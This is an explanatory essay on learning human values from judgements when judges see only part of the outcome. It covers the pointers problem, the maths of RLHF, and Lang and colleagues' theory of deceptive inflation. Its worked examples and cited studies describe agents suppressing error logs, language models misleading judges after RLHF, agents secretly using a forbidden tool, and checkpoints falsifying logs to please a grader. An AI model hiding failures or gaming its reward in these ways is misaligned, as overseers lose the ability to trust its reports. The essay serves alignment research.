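# Learning values from human judgements about states of the world that are hard to observe

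## Why people value states they cannot observe, and why such values are hard to teach

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to learn a machine's goals from people, usually from their choices and judgements, instead of from rules written by a programmer. In its most common form, people look at what a system has done or might do and say which result they prefer. This works well when people can see the result, but less well for hidden states, which are facts that matter to people but that they cannot check, such as whether a patient who smiles is in pain, whether a program deleted some files and then removed the evidence from its log, or whether a school reform will help children not yet born.

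*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes an AI that tries to learn what a person values by showing them snapshots of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. One world has a genocide under way in a country that few journalists visit, and another has none. Nobody can look over an entire world, so the person sees only a handful of pictures, and the killings usually do not appear in them. The person then ranks the two worlds about the same, although the difference between them matters more than anything in the pictures. Occasionally a picture does show mass graves, probably in a news broadcast, and the person ranks that world low. From such rankings the AI may conclude that people dislike seeing mass graves on the news.

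The state of a world is everything that is true of it, including the parts nobody looks at. An observation is what the judge, the person doing the ranking, sees of that state. A latent variable is a quantity that someone infers but never observes directly, such as the number of people still alive in a distant country. Most of what people care about is latent. A viewer infers from the light reaching the eye that there is a tree, a friend, or a friend in a bad mood.

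### How a machine learns from comparisons

The standard way to train a model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers show judges pairs of outputs and record which one each judge prefers. They then fit a reward model, a learned function that scores each output, so that its scores predict the judges' choices. Finally, the main model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use a reward model for this step because asking people about every output would be too expensive.

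Scores and choices connect through a rule that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(U(a) − U(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here U(a) is the score of option a, and σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If U(a) is 3 and U(b) is 1, the difference is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so judges should pick a about 88 times in 100. If the scores are equal, judges should split evenly. To fit the scores, the developers start from the judges' choices and search for the scores that make those choices most probable.

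Suppose judges compare snapshots of a world where the killings go unreported with snapshots of one where the same killings reach the news, and 88 in 100 prefer the first. The fitted reward gap between the two is 2. When they compare the unreported killings with a world at peace, the snapshots look alike, so the judges split evenly and the fitted gap is 0. The reward model therefore assigns a penalty of 2 to the news coverage and no penalty to the genocide. Collecting more rankings of the same sort would make both estimates more precise but would not correct them.

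The choice rule allows only for random mistakes, which average out over many judgements, but a judge who never sees the graves makes the same mistake every time. A system trained to maximise these scores is therefore rewarded for keeping killings out of the news and not for preventing them. Researchers have since proved, for more general settings, that training can go wrong in this way when judges see only part of what happens.

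### Why a state stays hidden

Hidden states differ in whether the truth about them could ever come out, and the choice of training method depends heavily on that.

Some states are hidden only because the event happened off camera or was recorded in a log that nobody reads. A developer can find out the truth by opening the log, adding a second camera or sending an inspector. Doing this for every case is impractical, so developers usually check a sample and use the results to train the system or to find out how often judges are wrong. But checking can become impossible as time passes. Wentworth mentions a person who went missing ten years ago. Someone may hope that this person is living happily somewhere and never find out whether they are.

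No one can directly observe another being's experience. A smile may be a fixed grimace, and a sharper photograph will not help, because the two can look the same. A person can say how they feel, though an animal cannot, and a doctor can measure heart rate or stress hormones. This evidence is useful, but a judge still has to interpret it. The feeling itself never becomes observable, so no one can later check the judge's guess against a trustworthy answer.

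States can also be hard to observe because they are distant in space or time. Strangers on another continent have neighbours who can see how they live and could report it. Distance in time is a harder problem. The results of a decision may take thirty years to appear, long after the training run has ended and perhaps after the judge has died. Developers can wait for early signs and hope that these predict the later results. But even an observer who waits thirty years will see only the results of the decision that was made. To judge whether it was the better decision, the observer would also need to know what would have happened under the alternative.

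Finally, the thing that someone values may not exist in the form they imagine. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. No inspection could reveal how happy the ghosts are. The person might learn that there are no ghosts, but this would not answer their question, and they would have to work out what to care about instead.

Many real cases are hard to observe in more than one of these ways. The welfare of people in the year 2100 is both distant and private. Whether an AI system suffers is private, and it may also be doubtful in concept, since nobody is sure that the word "suffer" refers to anything definite in a machine.

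### The pointers problem

Wentworth agrees that an AI should pursue what a person values and ignore the person's estimate of it, but argues that this aim is surprisingly hard even to state.

People care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet, so what they value depends on the state of the whole world, most of which they will never know. Thinking faster would not supply the missing data. More data of the same kind would not solve the problem either, because a grin and a grimace can look the same in a photograph. Even a complete physical description of the universe would leave a gap between the description and what people value, because people care about things like trees, cars and one another, and they had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

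A person wants others to actually be happy, so an AI that only convinces the person that others are happy has failed. But "happy" and "person" are terms in that person's own model of the world, and reality, or a more accurate model of it, may not contain anything that matches them. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables correspond to, and to define "correspond" precisely enough that a machine could learn from it.

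To show that the problem does not come from human irrationality, Wentworth considers an idealised person who reasons perfectly. This person has a causal model of the world with variables X, and a utility function u(X) that measures how good each possible world is. The person chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)], which is the average of u over the worlds the model allows, weighted by their probability. Because most of the variables in X are latent, the person can calculate E[u(X)] as an estimate of u(X) but may never learn the actual value of u(X).

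The idealised person need not calculate all of u either. To choose between two actions, they only need to know how u changes with the variables those actions affect. Similarly, a program can define an infinite list and compute only the entries that are used. A person can therefore value the happiness of people they have never thought about.

An AI built to help such a person can plan with the person's model of the world, but then it inherits the person's errors and predicts badly. If it plans with a better model of its own, that model may not contain the quantities that u takes as inputs. Designers can improve the AI's model but cannot choose the person's.

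Wentworth's cases go wrong at different points. In the case of the unreported genocide, the killings are real and fit the judge's idea of killing, and only the judge's estimate is wrong. Replacing the pictures with a list of the AI's possible actions for the person to rank would require the person to predict what each action will lead to, which takes more processing power and a more accurate model than anyone has. Some actions will not even fit into the person's model. A premodern thinker, for example, would have had no basis for ranking plans for genetic engineering.

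Values concerning people one will never meet are hard to infer for a different reason. An observer can learn someone's values from their behaviour only for things that the behaviour affects. If nothing a person does will ever affect a certain stranger, that person's choices give no evidence of how much the stranger's happiness matters to them, and this holds for a perfect reasoner too. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (Paul de Font-Reaulx, 2023) uses the term "value generalization problem" for the general difficulty that people care about far more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a small sample. The paper proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour, on the grounds that human values have a rational structure. For example, someone's reasons for minding a neighbour's pain might also indicate their attitude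 to a stranger's. This approach is promising for distant people but helps less with private states, where the AI may know exactly how much the stranger's happiness matters to someone and still not know whether the stranger is happy.

Unlimited data would not close that gap. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) defines the ambitious version of the task as learning, from human behaviour, a utility function good enough that a more capable AI could maximise it and do better by people than they would do for themselves. To test whether this is possible in principle, the essay assumes that the learner has unlimited computing power and data. The learner may place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of how they got there, and watch what they do. It could therefore put the distant stranger in the same room as the person, but the person would still see only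 the stranger's face.

In the ghost example, the concept itself fails, which isn't true of every concept. Wentworth contrasts ghosts with trees. Even an alien with a very different model of the world would probably notice the pattern that "tree" names, because it recurs all over the Earth and examining one tree helps to predict the next. If most human concepts are like "tree", they match patterns in the world that an AI could also find, but it is unsettled how many are. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 post on Wentworth's later mathematical work in this area, complains that the literature still has too few precisely worked examples. It is harder to tell whether happiness, suffering and a good life are concepts of this kind.

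Wentworth took the name of the problem from posts by Abram Demski, but was not entirely certain that they both meant the same thing by it. Several difficulties go by that name. One is that people can evaluate only a small part of what they care about, so they need help in judging. Another is the mismatch between two models of the world. A third arises once the AI acts on what it has learned, because changing what people value may be easier than providing it.

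The mismatch looks less hopeless from the point of view of the person who wants help. Suppose a manager wants the staff to be free of burnout and thinks of burnout as a single condition that people either have or lack. An AI with a finer model may find only poor sleep, overwork and cynicism that make one another worse, and no separate condition that matches burnout, so the manager's concept may have no exact translation. The manager can still reasonably trust the AI's estimates, as patients trust a good doctor's opinion of their health above their own, if those estimates are more accurate than the manager's by the manager's own standards. Agreement between the AI and the manager would be the wrong target, since the AI could achieve it by changing the manager's mind.

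A similar point makes the ghost case less serious but doesn't resolve it. Someone who lights incense once a year out of habit loses little on learning that there are no ghosts. But someone whose sense of honesty and family duty rests on the approval of dead ancestors would be devastated, and might not trust their own first reaction. Even if an AI predicted that reaction correctly, it would be too soon to treat it as the person's true values, because the person would want time to think, and perhaps some help.

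### Whether a grasp of human concepts is enough

Most of this argument predates large language models that converse well. Their success is the best reason to think that pointing at human values may be fairly easy.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, argues that the old problem of writing human values into a computer is close to a solution, provided that the standard is human-level judgement and not perfection. The essay criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose members had long argued that it would be hard to specify what people value. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated the difficulty with the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett observes that GPT-4, by contrast, mostly does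 what the user meant, and that it judges whether an outcome is good or bad about as reliably as an ordinary person. Developers could therefore ask a later model, one that also handles images, to judge outcomes and use its answers as a working "human value function". Models released since 2023 strengthen the premise that a model can make such judgements.

A short instruction, such as "make these people happy, and do not merely make them look happy", might be enough to direct a language model towards happiness itself rather than its outward signs. A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of human writing, and Anthropic wrote on its Alignment Science blog in 2026 that accurate prediction requires the model to learn rich cognitive patterns. Novels, diaries and medical histories often describe people who smile while miserable, and a model that equated happiness with smiling would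 predict such writing badly. A capable model therefore very probably has a concept of happiness that is distinct from its outward signs.

Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that evolution could not have aimed human motives directly at reproductive fitness, because for most of human history nobody had that concept. Language models, by contrast, learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers train them to behave in particular ways, which makes those concepts more likely to shape what the models pursue. Carlsmith also argues that people who count a chatbot's bizarre behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easier.

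The usual reply is that having a concept differs from pursuing what it refers to. Barnett's essay quotes a 2017 MIRI research agenda that gives the example of humans, who worked out the evolutionary purpose of sex and went on using contraceptives. It also quotes Soares, who holds that most of the difficulty lies in directing a powerful mind toward any goal at all. Barnett accepts the distinction and says that GPT-4 may not care about human values. Carlsmith also grants that a system can know what honesty is without any motive to be honest. The two sides still dispute how much of the original problem a usable value function removes.

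For hidden states, a model with human-level judgement solves less of the problem than it seems to. Somebody has to give the model a description or pictures of an outcome, and these are only observations. Given the same snapshots that the human judge saw, with no graves in them, the model will rank the two worlds as the judge did. Human-level judgement is a reasonable standard when everything relevant is visible, but in the genocide case it produced the wrong ranking. Even a model that correctly rates genocide as terrible will make this mistake, because nothing in the snapshots shows that one is happening. An AI that investigates for itself may have information that the description leaves out, but it might not report that information.

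Training can also reward the wrong aim. Imagine two models, one that tries to make people happy and one that tries to make judges believe that people are happy. Where the judges see accurately, the two behave alike and receive the same reward. Where the judges are mistaken, the second model receives at least as much reward, and often more. Any model clever enough to understand happiness also understands approval, so a better grasp of human concepts lets a model learn either aim, and the judges' rewards favour the wrong one. Good concepts learned early in training may well counteract this. Carlsmith's argument is a reason to hope so, and the good conduct of current models is some evidence for it, but much of that evidence comes from tasks on which people could tell good conduct from bad.

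It is also unclear how far the evidence applies to other kinds of training. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay from June 2025, argues that future systems will differ from current language models in important ways, and that learning to predict text is safer than reinforcement learning. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* takes a middle position, arguing that misaligned goals have already appeared in practice, but that the main reasons to expect them to be hard to fix do not yet apply. One of those reasons is heavy training on the outcomes of long tasks that involve influencing the world. Such tasks also involve more hidden states, because judges can see less of the result as tasks get longer and their effects get wider.

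*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, from March 2026, points out that the text a model learns from contains no examples of a well-behaved superintelligence. A model far more capable than people would therefore have to extrapolate from the human-like character that models have now, and the result may differ from what people would want on reflection. For a value such as the happiness of ghosts, the same problem could arise in much less capable models. A model that has learned from everything people have written about ghosts may still have no answer that the believer has already endorsed.

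Carlsmith avoids much of this problem by arguing that developers need only an AI that follows instructions safely, not one whose values they would trust to run the future. Such an AI can tolerate a good deal of error, much as an image classifier can be useful without agreeing with people about every picture, so getting the concept of happiness slightly wrong matters less. But a hospital that instructs the AI to keep its patients comfortable must still decide how to tell whether they are. If it rewards the AI for calm faces and tidy charts, training will favour those signs whether or not the patients are comfortable.

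## What preference training learns when judges see only part of what happened

If a hospital rewards an AI for patients' calm faces, whether the patients are also comfortable depends partly on what the judges take a calm face to mean. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed such cases mathematically and showed that when judges have a partial view, ordinary RLHF trains a system to do whatever looks best to them. They also proved that if this leads the system away from what is really best, then compared with the best system, the judges overrate it more, or it gives up something of value so that they underrate it less, or both.

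In their main example, an AI agent installs software on someone's computer. The agent first installs a driver for the graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the card. The judge sees only a log. If the CUDA installation fails, the log normally shows an error message, but the agent can add a short instruction to its command that discards error messages. The log then shows only the driver installation, as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

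### From the judge's belief to the fitted reward

The judge compares two runs of the agent. Let s stand for the whole sequence of states in a run, and O(s) for what the judge sees of it, which in this example is the log. The return G(s) is the total reward of the run by the judge's own values. Since the judge doesn't know s, they have to form a belief about it: B(s′ | o) is the probability they give to the run s′ after seeing the observation o. They then value the observation at the average return of the runs that could lie behind it:

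(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′), summed over all possible runs s′

Suppose stopping after the driver is worth 1 and a hidden CUDA failure lowers the total to −5. If a judge sees no mention of CUDA in the log and thinks these two explanations are equally likely, they value the log at −2.

Lang and colleagues assume that the judge chooses between runs by the Bradley–Terry rule, applied to these estimates:

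P(s₁ preferred to s₂) = σ(β × [(B·G)(O(s₁)) − (B·G)(O(s₂))])

The positive number β measures how reliably the judge picks the run they rate higher. Researchers call such a judge Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational, because the judge makes random mistakes, but fewer as the gap between the two runs' ratings grows.

Developers who use ordinary RLHF fit a return function, Ĝ, as if the judge had seen the runs themselves:

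P(s₁ preferred to s₂) = σ(β × [Ĝ(s₁) − Ĝ(s₂)])

With enough comparisons, the fitted probabilities match the judge's real ones. Two different inputs to σ never give the same output, so the differences inside the brackets must match as well:

Ĝ(s₁) − Ĝ(s₂) = (B·G)(O(s₁)) − (B·G)(O(s₂))

Now hold s₂ fixed as a reference run and let s₁ vary. Every term that involves s₂ becomes a constant, and adding a constant to all scores never changes which run scores highest. Apart from that constant, the developers have fitted what Lang and colleagues call the observation return:

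G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

A judge who saw everything would know which run took place, so G_obs would equal G. When the judge sees only part of the run, G_obs is their estimate of the return, and two runs that leave the same log always get the same score.

The last step of RLHF trains the agent's policy π, a rule for choosing actions. The policy's true value J(π) is the average of G over the runs it produces, and J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over the same runs. Developers want a policy with the highest J, but reinforcement learning on the fitted scores optimises for J_obs. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, does the same. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about ordinary RLHF and proposes correcting the inference from judgements by modelling what the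 judge believes.

In this derivation, the judge's belief B can be any set of probabilities that add up to 1, even an unreasonable one. The derivation does assume that the same run always produces the same observation. The algebra above would not hold if the log recorded events at random.

### Two ways of going wrong

When the log says nothing about CUDA, the judge in the example values the run at −2. If the agent hid a failure, the true return was −5, so the judge overestimates it by 3. If the agent simply stopped, the true return was 1 and the judge underestimates it by 3. In general, the two errors for a run are:

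Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

At most one of them can be above zero for any single run. A policy π that produces many different runs can have both, and Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are their averages under π.

Lang and colleagues use these averages to compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the judge overrates it more than the reference (a higher average overestimation error) and it also scores better in training (a higher J_obs). The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so an agent meets it even if it has merely found, by trial and error, that discarding error messages leads to higher scores.

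A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but a lower true value J. It gives the judge information that makes them less likely to underrate it, but gives up something more valuable to do so. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. Describing the work for the whole hour tells the adviser more about what the student did, but leaves no time for planning.

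The paper's central result, Theorem 4.5, connects these definitions to training. It assumes that observations are deterministic and that the judge is noisily rational in the sense above. If a policy π_obs maximizes J_obs but is not truly optimal, and a policy π* is truly optimal but does not maximize J_obs, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof is short. For every run, E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s), because whichever error is not zero accounts for the whole gap. Averaging over the runs of a policy gives:

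Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The policy π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so J_obs − J is larger for π_obs. The difference Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ equals J_obs − J, so π_obs must have a higher Ē⁺ than π*, a lower Ē⁻, or both. If Ē⁺ is higher, π_obs shows deceptive inflation, since its J_obs is also higher. If Ē⁻ is lower, it shows overjustification, since its J is also lower.

The theorem gives the form that a failure must take, but not how often training fails or how much is lost. An auditor also cannot use it to tell how good a policy is from the judge's errors alone. In one of the paper's small examples, the judge overrates the best available action because it looks the same as an even better outcome, and training still correctly selects it. In another, training selects an action that the judge underrates instead of the best action, because the best action looks like a disaster.

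The model idealizes the judge in some ways. Real people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, and nobody forms beliefs about every state of a computer. Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad with real judges. They also leave out some sources of error, such as an agent that writes its own reports to the judge, or a judge who sees everything now but wrongly predicts what will follow. *RLHS* (2025) treats wrong predictions as a separate problem.

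### When hiding an error stops paying

The full installation example shows how much the judge's suspicion matters. The driver is worth 1, and a working copy of CUDA is worth a further 10. A CUDA failure that appears in the log is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −(5 + r), where r ≥ 0 measures how much the judge minds the concealment itself. The installation succeeds with probability p. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge assigns probability p_hide to the agent having hidden a failure, and the remaining probability to it having stopped after the driver.

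Only three plans matter, because CUDA cannot work without the driver.

| Plan after installing the driver | True value J | Value to the judge J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 − p_hide(5 + r) |
| Install CUDA and log any error | 11 − 15(1 − p) | 11 − 15(1 − p) |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 11 − (15 + r)(1 − p) | 11 − (1 − p)(10 + p_hide(5 + r)) |

The second plan has the same value in both columns because its log always shows what happened. Under the third plan, a success is visible and brings the total to 11, but a failure produces the silent log, which the judge values at 1 − p_hide(5 + r).

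Suppose that p is above 1/3. Trying to install CUDA is then worth the risk, since 10p − 5(1 − p) is positive. If r is also above zero and failure is possible, the best plan is to install it and log any error. The plan that hides errors looks better to the judge by this amount:

J_obs(hide) − J_obs(log) = (1 − p) × [5 − p_hide(5 + r)]

This is positive when p_hide is below 5 / (5 + r) and negative above that. The agent always loses 5 from an open failure and loses p_hide(5 + r) from a silent log, so hiding has no advantage once the judge is suspicious enough to make the two losses equal. The chance of success does not affect this threshold, because the two plans differ only when the installation fails.

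If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, so training favours honesty only when the judge is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. If r is 5, the judge need only be more than 50% sure. If r is 0, the judge doesn't mind concealment as such, and hiding a failure keeps its advantage unless the judge is certain.

When p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_hide = 0.5, the plan that logs errors has a true value of 3.5 and the plan that hides them has a true value of 3. But the judge rates the plan that hides errors at 4.5, overrating it by 1.5 on average, so training selects it. This is deceptive inflation, because the judge never overrates the plan that logs errors.

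Lang and colleagues checked the formula by training reward models on the choices of a simulated judge and computing the best policy for each. The agent switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the values of r and p_hide that the formula predicted.

The log in the second example works the opposite way. The agent installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if the installation fails, so a log without NumPy could mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried it. The agent can also request a verbose log, which proves that the installation worked but which the judge would rather not have to read. Consider the version where the best plan is to install NumPy with the default log. If the judge tends to read a missing mention as success, training teaches the agent to skip NumPy,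 since it gets most of the credit without risking a visible failure. This is deceptive inflation. If the judge tends to assume the agent never tried, the agent learns to produce the unwanted verbose log, which is overjustification. With a success rate of one half and a penalty of 1 for verbosity, the agent switches between these behaviours when the judge sees no mention of NumPy and puts the chance that it was installed at 30%.

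### Why suspicion is not enough

In the first example, judges who are suspicious enough of silent logs can stop the agent from hiding its errors, provided that CUDA is likely enough to install and the judges mind concealment enough. Judges can learn this suspicion, but it fails as a remedy when the best action also produces a silent log.

Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only one time in ten. The best plan is to install the driver and stop, which is worth 1. But stopping always leaves a silent log, whereas trying to install CUDA and hiding any error leaves a silent log nine times in ten and a visible success the tenth time. The second plan therefore looks better to the judge than stopping, however suspicious the judge is. The difference is p × (10 + p_hide(5 + r)), which is positive whenever success is possible.

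With r = 1 and p_hide = 0.5, the agent learns to attempt the installation and hide any failure. A much more suspicious judge, with p_hide = 0.9, values stopping at −4.4, hiding at about −2.9 and logging at −2.5, so training selects the plan that logs errors. The agent openly attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't doing so in secret. The true value of this plan is −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping. The judge's suspicion has replaced deceptive inflation with overjustification. If the judge dislikes concealment more strongly, it rates stopping even lower, because the same silent log counts more heavily against the agent.

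A judge who knew the agent's policy would avoid this problem. If they knew that the agent always stops after the driver, they would read a silent log as stopping and set p_hide to 0. If they knew that it tries CUDA and hides its failures, they would set p_hide to 1. They would then value each plan at its true value and rate stopping highest. No single value of p_hide can achieve this, because the correct reading of a silent log depends on which policy produced it.

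Lang and colleagues prove in general that J_obs(π) = J(π) if the judge knows exactly which policy they are evaluating, knows how the environment works and updates their beliefs perfectly. The judge may be wrong about any particular run, but their overestimates and underestimates cancel out when averaged over all the runs of that policy. The result holds even if the judge sees nothing, because they could work out the average return from the policy alone.

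No judge can predict everything a large AI model does, and one who could would hardly need to train it by comparisons. The policy also changes during training, so a judge's beliefs may be accurate for last week's model but wrong for this week's. If the agent begins to hide errors after the developers have collected their comparisons, the fitted rewards still reflect how judges interpreted a log with no error messages before the hiding began.

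There are also cases where no way of judging would help. In another of the paper's examples, two outcomes look the same, and trying for the better one risks a third outcome that looks different. Suppose an agent can repair a fault or paint over it. Both leave a clean surface, but the repair occasionally leaves a visible crack. If the judges' comparisons favour clean surfaces, training selects painting, which never leaves a crack. If they favour cracks, training selects an agent that makes cracks on purpose. If they favour neither, training gives the agent no incentive to repair the fault. Someone has to check beneath the surface in at least some cases, because changing how the judges think cannot fix the problem while they see only the surface.

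### Evidence from people

In one of the first experiments with preference training, human judges rewarded a false appearance. OpenAI's 2017 report *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged it from video that did not show depth, and it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges see depth. This fix was easy because the missing fact was simple.

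Judges can miss more when tasks are longer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether people judged a model's answers less accurately after RLHF than before. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 experienced readers, who could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the second, a model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote short programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write tests and run it. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid the judges more for correct decisions.

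None of these judges took part in the training, which used an automatic reward in their place. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and another fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

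| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Judges' error rate before and after | Wrong answers approved before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The judges put in no less effort after RLHF. On programming, they spent slightly longer on each item (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but afterwards the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments were more consistent. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all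 of them. Models trained on actual correctness instead gave wrong answers that misled people far less often.

These numbers fit the theory well, but the training setup weakens them as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage and scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, which the critics estimate was too little to settle the answer in 86 to 88% of cases. Neither the reward models nor the model being trained usually had enough information to identify the right answer, so training could improve little except how persuasive the arguments sounded.

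Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, the full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer scored higher while getting worse at the task. They found that the setup had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the study with human judges. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model's limited view was deliberate, because the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information.

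In Lang and colleagues' terms, the critics changed O. A reward model given the whole passage can reward a correct answer for being correct. But in another run, the critics kept the newer model and some smaller changes while again withholding the passage from the reward model and shortening it for the model in training. Accuracy stayed near chance, but without the fall that had accompanied rising rewards in the original setup, so a partial view does not always produce the failure. The human results are still a fair measurement of how far a model can mislead careful people given a few minutes. They are weak evidence that normal training produces such a model, though Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

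### Results from newer models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often Llama-3-8b made explicitly positive claims about a feature without grounds for them. When the model had information that the truth was negative, such claims rose from 11.8% of cases before RLHF to 67.9% after it. When it had no information about the truth, they rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The paper concludes that RLHF increases deception more when the truth is unknown. This is correct in percentage points, but the proportional increase was larger when the model had information that the truth was negative. The unknown cases also fall outside Lang and colleagues' model, in which the agent sees the full state and only the judge does not. An agent that lacks this information can still learn to make confident positive claims because they earn a better score.

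In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching for information. The agents also had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. Before reinforcement learning, three small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) used the tool in less than 1% of cases. After training that rewarded success at the task without checking how the agents achieved it, all three used the tool in more than 99% of cases. The share of questions they answered correctly without the tool fell from 16–33% to zero.

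These agents mostly broke the rule without disguising it, because the reward did not depend on the rule. In 5 to 15% of cases, they used the forbidden tool and presented the result as an ordinary search. Undisguised use is still a failure of the kind the theory describes, because the reward is too high for every answer obtained with the tool. A developer who checks only the agents' statements for lies would probably miss most of the problem. The experiment made cheating unusually easy and well rewarded, so the figure of nearly 100% shows how far training can push an agent when a shortcut is available, but it is weak evidence of how often real tasks contain one.

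Lang and colleagues' agent does not need to know anything about its judge, because trial and error is enough. More capable models can also act on what they believe about the judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested this by giving opposite beliefs to copies of early and late training checkpoints from the line of OpenAI's o3. Some copies believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and others believed the reverse. The study then measured how often each copy broke an explicit promise or falsified a log. The early checkpoint behaved much the same under either belief, but the late one deceived considerably more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task.

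This is closer to trying to please the judge than anything in the installation example, where the agent only repeats what has scored well. It also means that a model can behave honestly in one setting because it believes the grader rewards honesty, then falsify a log in another where it believes the grader rewards results.

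## Correcting for what the judge believed

Ordinary RLHF treats a judgement as an evaluation of what actually happened. Developers who know what the judge believed had happened can treat the judgement as an evaluation of that instead. When people approved of the simulated robot whose hand was only in front of the object, they believed it had grasped the object. Their approval is good evidence that they value grasping, so a developer who knows about the mistake can reward only real grasps.

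Lang and colleagues worked out how much developers can learn this way. Sometimes the judge's choices are enough to determine everything about the judge's values that matters for training. In other cases, dangerous gaps remain even if developers have unlimited data and know exactly what the judge believes.

### What developers need to know

The correction adds one step to the fitting of rewards. For each candidate set of rewards, developers calculate the return of every run, average those returns using the judge's beliefs, and use the averages to predict the judge's choices. They keep the rewards that predict the choices best. Ordinary RLHF leaves out the averaging. To include it, developers need to know:

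- what the judge saw of each run;
- which runs the judge thought could lie behind that observation, and how likely each one seemed, which is the belief B(s′ | o);
- how the judge turns estimates into choices, including the reliability β;
- what really happened in the runs used for training, so that the corrected rewards can score the actual events.

Developers who produced the log themselves usually know what the judge saw, though a judge may only skim it. Lang and colleagues prove that in some cases it is enough to know only how likely each observation is, given the run.

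The last item on the list is easy to overlook. In the software-installation example, the training system has access to the computer's full state, even though the judge sees only the log. But no record of a hospital patient contains the patient's pain. In that case, the correction could establish that judges care about comfort rather than calm faces, but developers still would not know which patients were comfortable.

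### What the judge's choices leave open

Suppose a cleaning robot either washes a floor or only wets it. Both leave the floor shiny, and a judge who sees a photo of a shiny floor thinks the two are equally likely. The judge rates the photo at 2, on a scale where leaving the floor alone is worth 0. Developers can conclude only that washing and wetting are worth 2 on average. Washing could be worth 4 and wetting 0, both could be worth 2, or washing could be worth −6 and wetting 10. A robot trained on the last pair of values would never wash a floor.

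Now suppose that some photos also show a bucket of dirty water. The judge takes this as a sign of washing, gives it a probability of 0.9, and rates these photos at 3.6. Only one of the three pairs fits both ratings:

| Value of washing | Value of wetting | Predicted rating, shiny floor only | Predicted rating, with dirty water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −6 | 10 | 2 | −4.4 |

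No other pair of values fits both ratings, because the ratings give two equations with two unknowns. The bucket helps because it changes the judge's belief. If the judge had ignored it and still thought washing and wetting were equally likely, the new photos would have added nothing.

Theorem 5.2 in Lang and colleagues' paper generalises this calculation. Let G be the judge's true return function and Ĝ another one. Ĝ predicts exactly the same choices as G if and only if

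Ĝ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

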